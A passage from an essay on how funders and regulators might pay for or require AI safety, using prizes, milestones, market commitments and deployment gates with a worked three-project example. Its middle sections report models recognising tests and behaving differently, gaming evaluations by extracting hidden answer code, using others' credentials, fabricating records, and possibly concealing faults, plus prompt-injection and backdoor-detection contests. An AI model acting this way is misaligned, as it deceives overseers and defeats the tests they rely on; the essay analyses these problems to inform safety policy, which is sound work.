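*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much more burdensome one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and *σ*² is the noise in the measure.

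Suppose the worker doesn't mind risk, so the bottom of the fraction is 1, and both tasks have a value of 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, *C*₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full value of 1. If they compete for the worker's time and *C*₁₂ is half of *C*₂₂, the best rate falls to 0.5. If each task makes the other easier and *C*₁₂ is minus half of *C*₂₂, the best rate rises to 1.5.

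The effect of paying for measured safety results depends on whether the measured work helps unmeasured safety work or competes with it for staff. Experiments to reduce a known fault may give researchers tools for finding unknown ones, in which case paying more for measured results helps with both. But if the same staff could either raise a score or search for faults the score misses, paying more for the score draws them away from the search.

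Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract in their model has no performance pay at all if effort on one task replaces effort on the other and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Any performance pay would lead the worker to put all their effort into the measured task. Under a fixed wage, the worker is indifferent between the tasks and will divide their time as the employer asks. This assumes that people do some work willingly without extra pay, which is more plausible for a salaried safety team than for a company racing its competitors.

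They suggest separating the jobs, so that some people do the measurable tasks for performance pay and others do the rest for a salary. A funder could similarly offer prizes for measurable safety properties and grants for research that has no good measure. Another remedy is to make competing activities less rewarding, which a charge on the harm from R would do.

In the laboratory example, suppose the funder pays 1 for every point by which a project raises the safety-test score.

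| Project | Private gain before payment | Payment | Private gain after payment | Change in outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | 4 | +8 | −1 |
| Q | −2 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| R | +6 | 5 | +11 | +7 |

R, the only harmful project, receives the largest payment, while Q only breaks even. Unless the laboratory does Q out of goodwill, the funder pays 9 for P and R, which the laboratory would have done anyway, and social value stays at 4. A slightly higher rate would make Q profitable and raise social value to 7, at a total cost of just over 11. If we again assume that raising each dollar of tax costs the economy 30 cents, the economy loses about 3.3 to gain 3 in social value. Paying 3 to every project with a safety label would have cost less.

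If the laboratory has staff for only two projects, no rate will lead it to choose Q. At a rate of *s* per point, P earns 4 + 4*s*, Q earns −2 + 2*s* and R earns 6 + 5*s*, so Q always earns the least.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models raise a difficulty that does not arise with teachers' pay, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*.

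*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It asked each model about the origin of 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

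Models' reasoning sometimes mentions, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of its scheming test runs. They also report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, which developed both models, later found significantly more of these remarks in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. In the system card for Mythos 5 (the safety document that accompanies its release), Anthropic adds that this awareness is not always put into words. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognize tests.

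A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a payment only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. A newer experiment by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), did find a difference. Given a task with a tempting way to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

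Fable 5.2's results are more worrying for a funder because it cheated in almost none of the benchmark's other traps but still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. A prize for a low cheating rate could therefore reward a model for spotting traps rather than for not cheating.

The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared a test of whether models respect warnings with roughly similar cases from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test seem to explain much of this gap. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where they correctly inferred its purpose, but only 22.8 percent of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious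 instructions. A funder therefore can't correct test scores by a fixed amount, because the error depends on what each model thinks the test is for.

Developers could help by reporting how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 attributes a concrete choice to test awareness in 43 percent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes at least one case in which an outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, which would have held up any payment that depended on the assessment.

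### One model with three scores

Testers can also disagree about what a result means even when they agree on everything the model did. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

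| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. A time horizon measures capability, but the same dispute could arise over a safety score. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 24 hours. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, puts the model below that threshold, while both alternatives put it above. Even the standard method wouldn't settle a lawsuit, because its uncertainty interval includes 24 hours. The parties could agree in advance on how to treat cheating, but they would still need to detect it and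 decide whether an unforeseen trick counted.

The evaluation also shows how hard it is to be a fully independent third party. METR relied on OpenAI for access and confidential information, so OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Which safety properties a third party can verify

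Some properties are much easier to verify than others. The table ranks five of them from easiest to hardest.

| Property | What a third party can do | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| A formally proved property of a piece of software | Check every step of the proof by computer | The proof covers only what the specification states |
| Hardware that verifies how chips use compute | Test a device against a technical standard and try to tamper with it | The owner may find a physical attack that the testers missed |
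| Resistance to a defined attack | Repeat the same attack on every system | Real attackers change their methods |
| A low rate of a defined error | Count errors in a sample of tasks | Rare errors need huge samples, and real tasks keep changing |
| Absence of hidden goals | Search for signs of them | A system with hidden goals may behave well whenever it suspects a test |

Delaney similarly considers verifying compute use the most promising field for prizes, because engineers can specify a useful device in detail. He doubts that anyone could specify a solution to alignment in the same detail. But the properties that are easiest to verify tend to be the furthest from the harm. For example, a device might prove that a company's chips are used only to serve customers without showing what the models do for those customers.

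Resistance to a defined attack is a useful middle case. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page. The testing company Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on many models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the probability of compromise ranged from 2.3 percent for the best model to 94.3 percent for the worst. With gaps this large, even a noisy test could identify systems that deserve a payment, though it wouldn't show how well they resist attacks outside the test.

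When testing for hidden goals, finding few faults may not be reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly easy to see, which made METR more confident that OpenAI could catch worse ones. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A funder can't write a simple contract around evidence that could indicate either safety or concealment.

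It may be easier to verify that a tool finds hidden faults than that a system has none. A jury can plant faults in some models and see whether the tool detects them. In the example, a payment for finding planted faults would reward Q but not P or R. Paying slightly more than 2 would be enough to get Q done, which raises social value from 4 to 7. The weakness of this test is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

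### Ways to strengthen a weak test

Secret test sets make results harder to fake, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But the contents can leak, as when GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop a model from recognizing it as a test. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can detect even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

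Random trials can miss the inputs an enemy would choose, so developers can pay outsiders to search for them. Anthropic has run a one-week bug bounty for prompt injection against Opus 4.8. A week in which no one reports a fault is stronger evidence of safety when the reward is larger. If an attack takes $50,000 worth of expert time to find and the bounty pays $10,000, few people will look for it. Bengio and colleagues note that faults also often escape testers who have limited access or resources. Automated attackers may lower the cost of the search. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of compute to search for misbehaviour, and Infobae reports that these auditors caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

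With delayed payment, the funder waits to see how the work performs in real use before paying. A reader's comment on Delaney's essay proposes that ten successive juries judge each year's contributions, one a year for ten years. But waiting makes the payment worth less to researchers. To someone who needs a 20 percent annual return, 100 in five years is worth about 40 today. Five years may also be too short to reveal a rare disaster, since a system with a 1 percent chance of causing one each year has a 95 percent chance of causing none in that time. And withholding a reward wouldn't stop R, which is profitable without one.

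Inspecting a model's internals can reveal things that its behaviour does not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes, simple statistical classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. In another experiment, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. If such adjustments worked reliably on models that nobody had trained to misbehave, they would largely meet the fourth condition.

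A prize jury could use these methods only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals and it could interpret them correctly. Bengio and colleagues caution that current techniques depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Payment would also give the developer a reason to train its model until the probe gave the right reading. OpenAI faces a similar temptation with its models' written reasoning, and METR credits it for not training against that reasoning, since such training would put pressure on the models to conceal their intentions. A funder could likewise forbid training against probes, but it would then have to inspect the developer's training records as well as the finished model.

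## Prizes and milestone payments for demonstrated safety

A funder with a test it trusts must still decide what to promise for passing it. An *inducement prize* is a sum the funder announces in advance for whoever reaches a stated goal. A *recognition prize*, such as the Nobel, rewards past work and sets no target. A *milestone payment* is an inducement prize for one step toward a larger goal, with another payment for the next step. In an *advance market commitment*, the funder promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a stated standard. The supplier earns money on each unit instead of receiving a lump sum as a prize winner does, so it has a reason to build a factory as well as a prototype.

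In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) point out two differences between inducement prizes and grants. A prize funder pays only if someone reaches the goal, and it doesn't have to decide in advance who should try or by what method. The second difference is the main attraction of prizes when safety and capability knowledge are entangled.

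### A European programme of safety milestones

Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the German research institute ZEW, describe how the European Union could run such a scheme for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Officials would pick a kind of failure, such as false statements in response to factual questions, and set the level of safety and the minimum general performance that a model must reach. The first developer whose model meets both conditions would win the whole reward, and the others could compete for the next milestone, which would be harder and pay more. Firms, universities and other institutions could enter, though the EU might restrict the contest to European ones.

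To measure safety, one group would try to make the model misbehave while another checked whether it had. For general performance, the economists suggest public comparisons like Chatbot Arena, where people judge models against each other in blind tests.

Their reason for using milestones comes from the history of capability research. Developers raised billions of dollars because they could show investors that larger models trained on more data improve predictably. A series of safety milestones might lead someone to an equally predictable method for making models safer. No one yet knows whether such a method exists, but the EU would pay little to find out, since it owes nothing if nobody reaches the first milestone.

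The EU would also have to set the reward. It wants the smallest sum that attracts serious contenders, but a developer that hopes to win has a reason to exaggerate what it needs. Rehse, Valet and Walter propose a procedure called choice-matching:

1. The EU announces that it intends to spend a significant sum, and developers register. Only those who register can win the next milestone.
2. It asks a random sample of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first.
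3. It also asks how much they would pay for an advanced AI chip.
4. It offers each respondent chips at the price named by another respondent who gave a similar answer about the reward. Ideally, the respondent has to buy.

Suppose a developer needs a reward of $50 million and values a chip at $30,000, but claims to need $80 million. Developers who really need $80 million probably plan to use more compute, so they might value a chip at $40,000. The developer that exaggerates would have to pay that price, losing $10,000 per chip, or $10 million on a thousand chips. If its false claim raised the prize by $5 million and it had a one in five chance of winning, the larger prize would be worth only $1 million to it on average, much less than it would lose on the chips.

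The procedure seems to discourage developers from overstating the reward they need, but not from understating it. A developer that claimed to need just $30 million would benefit by getting its chips at the lower price that less ambitious developers named. If many did this, the EU would set the prize too low for anyone to pursue. The economists' advice to err on the high side would help. They also concede that developers might misunderstand the procedure, or collude to push the reward up.

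Paying only the first to finish makes the necessary reward larger. If five equally able developers compete and each must spend 10, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the prize must exceed 50 for all five to enter. Four of them then spend 10 and receive nothing. That may still be worthwhile if the funder had no idea which of the five would succeed.

### Why a safe model must also be useful

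A model that outputs nothing never makes a false statement, so without the performance floor, a prize for safety could go to a useless model. A 2025 Amazon contest dealt with a milder form of this problem. Some teams built automated attackers and others defended AI coding models against them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the scoring penalised defenders who blocked too much.

But a floor also rewards capability, because Chatbot Arena scores tend to rise with general capability. A developer whose model is safe but falls below the floor can qualify by training a larger one. Suppose the larger training run, R, would lift a laboratory's model over the floor but would lose the laboratory 1 unit without a prize. Any prize above 1 unit makes R profitable for the laboratory, even though R causes 7 units of outside harm.

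A capability floor gives leading developers no added reason to build more capable models, because they are already above it. The extra capability would come mainly from developers who are catching up. Rehse, Valet and Walter count this as a benefit because they hope the programme will revive AI development in Europe. A funder that cared only about safety could set the floor at the level of models anyone can already download. Contestants could then start from one of those models and spend their money on making it safer, though a technique that works on an older model may fail on the newest.

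### A perfect prize applied to the three projects

Suppose the funder can measure harm perfectly and pays 1 for every unit of outside harm that a project removes.

| Project | Private gain before payment | Payment | Private gain after payment | Change in outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a training method | +4 | 1 | +5 | −1 |
| Q, an auditing tool | −2 | 5 | +3 | −5 |
| R, a larger training run | +6 | 0 | +6 | +7 |

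The laboratory now takes on Q but also keeps R, because a prize rewards reductions in harm without charging for increases. With all three projects carried out, social value rises from 4 to 7, one short of the best result. The public pays 6, but just over 2.4 would have been enough, since Q becomes worthwhile for the laboratory at any rate above 0.4 per unit. Choice-matching is meant to find that lower figure.

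A prize can stop R if it depends on all the laboratory's projects, for example by paying for their net reduction in harm. P and Q together remove 6 units of harm, but adding R turns this into a net increase of 1, so the laboratory would get no prize. At a rate of 1 per unit, the laboratory would still choose P and R, which earn it 10, over P and Q, which earn it 8 including the prize. Above a rate of about 1.33, it would drop R, and society would get the full 8 at a public cost of just over 8.

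Using a prize to draw a laboratory away from a harmful project becomes unaffordable when the project is very profitable. If R earned 60 and caused 70 units of harm, the funder would have to offer more than 62 to get the laboratory to give it up. Prizes are therefore much better at getting neglected work done than at stopping lucrative work.

### What earlier prizes bought

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that this bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, the Gates Foundation and five countries promised $1.5 billion. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine for at most $3.50 a dose. A firm that committed to supply a tenth of the projected need received a tenth of the fund, as a bonus on its first doses. By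 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, with enough doses for more than 50 million children a year.

Economists and health campaigners disagree about how much of this the commitment achieved. Michael Kremer, who first proposed such commitments, and his co-authors compared the programme with the introduction of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did, and they estimate that at the slower pace the world would have lost 12 million years of healthy life. The estimate rests on a single comparison vaccine. Donald Light, a health policy researcher, put the cost at $4,722 per child saved and argued that extending older vaccines would save more lives for the money. Kudymowa and colleagues could not find out how that figure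 was calculated.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the money did little to speed up research, and that 82 percent of it went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Christopher Snyder, one of Kremer's co-authors, replied to the reviewers that the organisers had chosen a product close to completion because the obstacle was the cost of factories. His reply seems fair, but it weakens the vaccine programme as a precedent for AI. Rehse, Valet and Walter cite the programme in support of their scheme, but they also say that safe generative AI needs a technological breakthrough. When Kudymowa and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had tested a market commitment on a product still far from completion.

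Evidence on inducement prizes is also limited. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to estimate the effect of these prizes on invention. It covered English agricultural competitions between 1839 and 1939, where an additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents in one version of the analysis. The reviewers guess that a large modern prize typically attracts private spending of 2 to 10 times its cash value, but they suspect researchers mostly study successful prizes. They also find that prestige tends to motivate entrants more than money does.

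Many prizes never find a winner. Google's $30 million Lunar X Prize, for example, ended after ten years without one. The reviewers summarise work by the economic historian Zorina Khan, who found that institutions offering prizes for industrial inventions in the 18th and 19th centuries never awarded most of them. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) reports better results. Leaving aside a series of newspaper aviation prizes with mixed outcomes, its table lists 7 prizes that had been won, 11 still open and none that had lapsed. But the table is based on only 10 to 12 hours of searching, and prizes that were won are easier to find.

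Khan also found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas tended to take them to market, leaving the prizes to people with worse ideas. This is partly welcome for a safety funder, because P is profitable without a prize, and the prize is meant to attract work like Q, which has no market.

### Prizes for AI safety so far

The Inverse Scaling Prize paid for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Such tasks are useful when safety and capability are entangled, because a developer cannot improve its score just by training a bigger model. In one winning entry, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, such as setting π to 462, and larger models were more likely to stick to the usual meaning. To guard against easy wins, the organisers ran each task on models that entrants could not see, and had people check the answers, because anyone can produce inverse scaling by marking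 right answers as wrong (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, but none met the criteria for the $20,000 second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize.

Most of the winning results did not hold on a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the eleven tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Showing the model a single worked example removed the steady decline on the remaining four. The largest model still did badly on several tasks, so the tasks did expose real weaknesses. But a funder that had adopted them as a measure of safety independent of capability would have had to replace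 most of them once this model was tested.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest that paid for ideas rather than data. The topic was *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report the information it holds even when we can't check the answer. Imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show, and a thief who takes the diamond and fools the camera. We want to train a "reporter" that reports that the diamond is gone, but training might instead produce one that gives the answer a person watching the camera would believe.

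Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It won at least $5,000 if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it, and up to $50,000 if it was original and promising enough. The center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won $50,000, according to Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), where forecasters had put the chance at 31 percent.

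The judges published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 percent of the entries. One family penalised a reporter whose answers change sharply when the AI's internal state has barely changed. The judges replied that the AI might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small change with a large effect on the meaning. As the rules anticipated, the winning ideas were refuted almost immediately, and the prize money paid for a better understanding of the difficulties. The judges admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. Such inconsistency hardly matters for a $5,000 prize, but it might lead a company that had spent millions on its entry to sue.

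SafeBench offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Its rules, set out in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, required entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". Judges therefore had to make the distinction that outcome-based instruments are meant to avoid, though they applied it to finished tests rather than proposals. The Center for AI Safety's 2025 newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* lists eight winners from nearly 100 entries. One of them, Cybench, sets models 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Anthropic and government AI institutes in the United States and Britain were already using it, so it had proved useful in practice. But it measures a dangerous ability, and a developer could train on similar challenges to make its model better at hacking.

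Two other winners are closer to what a safety prize needs. AgentDojo tests how useful AI agents are and how well they resist attack (Invariant Labs, *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition*, 2025), so it could supply both a milestone's safety target and its performance floor. Poser consists of 324 pairs of models, one well behaved and one deceptively misaligned, which researchers must tell apart using only the models' internal workings. A funder could use a test like that to pay for Q.

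Developers and governments also reward people for breaking safeguards. In a challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI institute, the five leading contestants each achieved 924 breaks, and the best paid of them earned about $9,300. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant, ndurner, reports that a contest to find faults in OpenAI's gpt-oss models drew more than 600 submissions, and that one team's finding also applied to another OpenAI model. Such findings should not stay valid for long, because the developer ought to fix the faults. But these contests pay for finding faults, and whether anyone repairs them depends on the developer's other incentives.

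### Compute verification and the billion-dollar panel

All these contests were cheap to enter, and they paid for tests, ideas and lists of faults. None paid for a safer system. Delaney considers what a much richer funder could buy. He prefers compute verification to alignment as a target because it is easier to specify. He suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to *inference* (running finished models for users), so that nobody could train new models there.

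Suppose such a device would cost $8 million to develop and $800 to make. A promise to buy 10,000 of them at $2,000 each would give the supplier $12 million above its production costs, enough to cover development and leave a profit. A promise to buy only 5,000 would give it $6 million, which is less than the development cost, so nobody would build the device. The funder therefore has to commit to a quantity as well as a price. The vaccine programme is a better precedent for this device than for safe generative AI, because the device is fairly close to existing engineering.

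Entanglement is also a smaller problem, because a device that restricts chips adds nothing to what a model can do. But the device prevents no harm until a law or agreement requires companies to install it, so a funder might spend $20 million on hardware that is never used. The spending might still be worthwhile if governments have not reached such an agreement partly because no working device exists.

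Delaney considers a grand prize for solving alignment, perhaps billions of dollars, to be paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that someone has succeeded. Relying on a panel avoids having to write a technical specification, but he doubts that one big prize at the end is the best approach, since progress will probably come in many small steps.

The prize also seems unlikely to motivate either small research groups or leading AI companies. For a small group that needs a 20 percent annual return, a 1 percent chance of winning $1 billion in ten years is worth about $1.6 million today, which would have to cover a decade of salaries and compute. A leading company could afford to compete, but a reliably aligned system would probably earn it far more than $1 billion in sales. A mistaken award could also do harm by giving every developer an excuse to stop looking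 for problems.

Delaney sees two advantages in paying late. A funder whose investments do very well could more than double its money in the meantime, and future AI systems might help with the judging. A reader replies that the funder gains from waiting only if it expects a higher return than the researchers do. If both expect to double their money in a year, researchers value a prize of £1 million now as much as one of £2 million in a year.

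Delaney's suggestions that fall between hardware and alignment are more promising. In *AI control*, people try to use a powerful model safely even if it is working against them. A funder could plant malicious behaviour in a strong model and reward whoever uses a weaker model to build a supervisor that catches this behaviour with a stated reliability, within a compute limit. Delaney also mentions a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked people to find the trigger for hidden behaviour planted in a model. Such contests have clear winners, and the organisers can plant different behaviour each year to keep entrants from training for the previous test.

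### Who can afford to enter, and who learns the method

Anyone with modest means can enter a contest to find a hidden trigger. The European scheme is formally open to universities, but its performance floor requires a competitive model. One remedy is to pay part of the money early. In a US government contest for AI systems that find and repair software faults, each of the seven finalists received $2 million, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave over $1 million in credits for using their models. Amazon gave each team in its contest $250,000 in sponsorship, plus computing credits. These contests combine grants with prizes, so the organisers have to choose whom to support. If they choose by results in an earlier round, they still don't have to decide whose work counts as safety research.

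Prizes also discourage sharing. A team that publishes a useful partial result helps its rivals win, so several teams may spend money on the same intermediate step. Delaney would offer smaller prizes for partial results and instructive failures, on condition that the winners publish them. ARC Prize, a contest for abstract reasoning, did something similar in 2024. Nobody won the grand prize, but the organisers paid $25,000 for the best score and open-sourced the winning entries.

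SafeBench made publication the default, with exceptions for dangerous material, while Rehse, Valet and Walter leave it optional. Compulsory publication makes a prize less attractive to companies, which would lose the advantage of keeping their method secret. In AI Frontiers, Yonathan Arbel suggests two ways to reduce this problem. Inventors could patent safety techniques but would have to license them to everyone at modest royalties. The US president could also award a medal to about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. The evidence that prestige motivates entrants supports the medal. Arbel's claim that companies cannot reliably fake prestige is less convincing, because a laboratory could top a safety leaderboard with R.

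A funder can safely require prize winners to publish auditing tools, but it would first need to know the size of the capability externality before requiring them to publish training methods. If ten similar laboratories used the auditing tool from Q, outside harm would fall by 50, compared with 5 for one laboratory. If they used the training method from P, outside harm would fall by 10 if faster capability does 4 units of harm at each laboratory, as originally estimated, but would rise by 10 if it does 6.

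## Allowing deployment only after safety is shown

A prize can get neglected safety work done, but to stop a harmful project it has to be larger than the project's profit. A deployment gate makes that profit depend on showing that the system is safe. A developer with a capable model ready to sell will therefore pay for whatever work the model needs to pass, whether or not anyone calls it safety research.

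### How a gate differs from similar rules

A rule acts as a gate when it requires the developer to show that a system is safe before deploying it. A system whose safety is unknown then stays off the market, whereas it would stay on sale if officials could only withdraw systems they had found to be dangerous.

Under a disclosure duty, a developer must publish its risk assessment but may release the system however bad the assessment is. An audit may reveal that a company broke its own safety rules, but if a bad report doesn't block release, the company risks only a fine or embarrassment. Limits on training apply earlier than a deployment gate, because they forbid developers to build certain systems at all. They can prevent harm from models that a company uses in-house or that thieves steal. But nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so these limits usually depend on a proxy for risk,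 such as compute.

### The gate applied to the three projects

Suppose a regulator can measure outside harm and caps the total that the laboratory's projects may add. The table shows the laboratory's most profitable lawful choice under each cap.

| Ceiling on added outside harm | Projects carried out | Private gain | Change in outside harm | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | P, R | 10 | +6 | 4 |
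| From 1 to just under 6 | P, Q, R | 8 | +1 | 7 |
| From −1 to just under 1 | P | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| From −6 to just under −1 | P, Q | 2 | −6 | 8 |
| Below −6 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a ceiling of 1, the laboratory does all three projects. It loses 2 on Q, the auditing tool, but Q removes enough harm for the laboratory to go ahead with R, the larger training run, which earns 6. Society gets 7, as it did with the subsidy and the perfect prize, but this time the public pays only for running the gate.

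Lowering the ceiling to 0 reduces social value to 5. The laboratory can't get R under the ceiling even with Q, so it drops R and then has no reason to do Q. To induce safety work, a standard has to be too strict for the developer's existing plans but within reach if it does the extra work. A ceiling of −2 would give the best result, because the laboratory would have to reduce outside harm before releasing anything, and P earns enough to pay for Q. But a regulator that required slightly more than P and Q can deliver would shut the laboratory down.

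Small errors in measuring harm can therefore have large effects. If P, the training method, actually adds 1 unit of harm instead of removing 1, the three projects together add 3. Under a ceiling of 1, the laboratory would do P alone, for a social value of 3. A charge of 1 per unit of harm would still lead it to do P and Q, for a social value of 6.

A ceiling of 1 would also stop the version of R that earned 60 and caused 70 units of harm, with no need for a prize of more than 62.

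The ceiling leads to Q only because it counts all the projects together. If the regulator judged each release separately, it would reject R for its 7 units of harm and give no credit for Q, unless the auditing tool made R less harmful. A gate applied to one system at a time will mostly encourage developers to improve the system awaiting release. They would still have little reason to build tools that mainly help inspect other companies' systems.

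### Safety cases

Several hazardous industries use *safety cases* to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is a structured argument supported by evidence. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the safety case and the regulator checks it for flaws. This approach could suit AI, because there is no settled list of precautions for regulators to prescribe.

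*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. Inability is probably the easiest to show, but that argument stops working as models improve. To keep releasing stronger models, a developer then has to fund research on controls or on making models trustworthy. Requiring developers to show safety before deployment can therefore increase demand for safety research as capability grows, even if safety and capability research are entangled.

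Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. An AI developer has a financial reason to make the same assumption. Since models can also recognise when they are being tested, a regulator would need enough expertise and access to look for flaws in the developer's safety argument.

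### What gates did for cars and medicines

American car regulation is the best-known example of a *technology-forcing* rule, which sets a standard existing technology can't meet. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Manufacturers could not sell a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified it.

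In 1972, the EPA refused to give the manufacturers an extra year to meet the limits. A federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because a mistaken refusal could do great economic damage, and in 1973 the agency granted the year but set interim limits. The interim limits were still strict enough that most new American cars in 1975 had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. After further delays, the original hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

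These dates alone don't prove that the rule caused the invention. But drivers gained little from cleaner exhaust, so it is hard to see why manufacturers would have put an expensive device on millions of cars without the rule. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, stress competition in research and the EPA's credibility. Honda met the 1975 limits with a new engine that needed no converter, which weakened its rivals' claim that the limits were impossible to meet. The rule allowed this because it limited emissions without prescribing a method.

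An AI regulator would face the same temptation to give way if the only systems that failed were the ones everybody wanted. It would also find safety harder to measure than car emissions, and even emissions tests can be fooled. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

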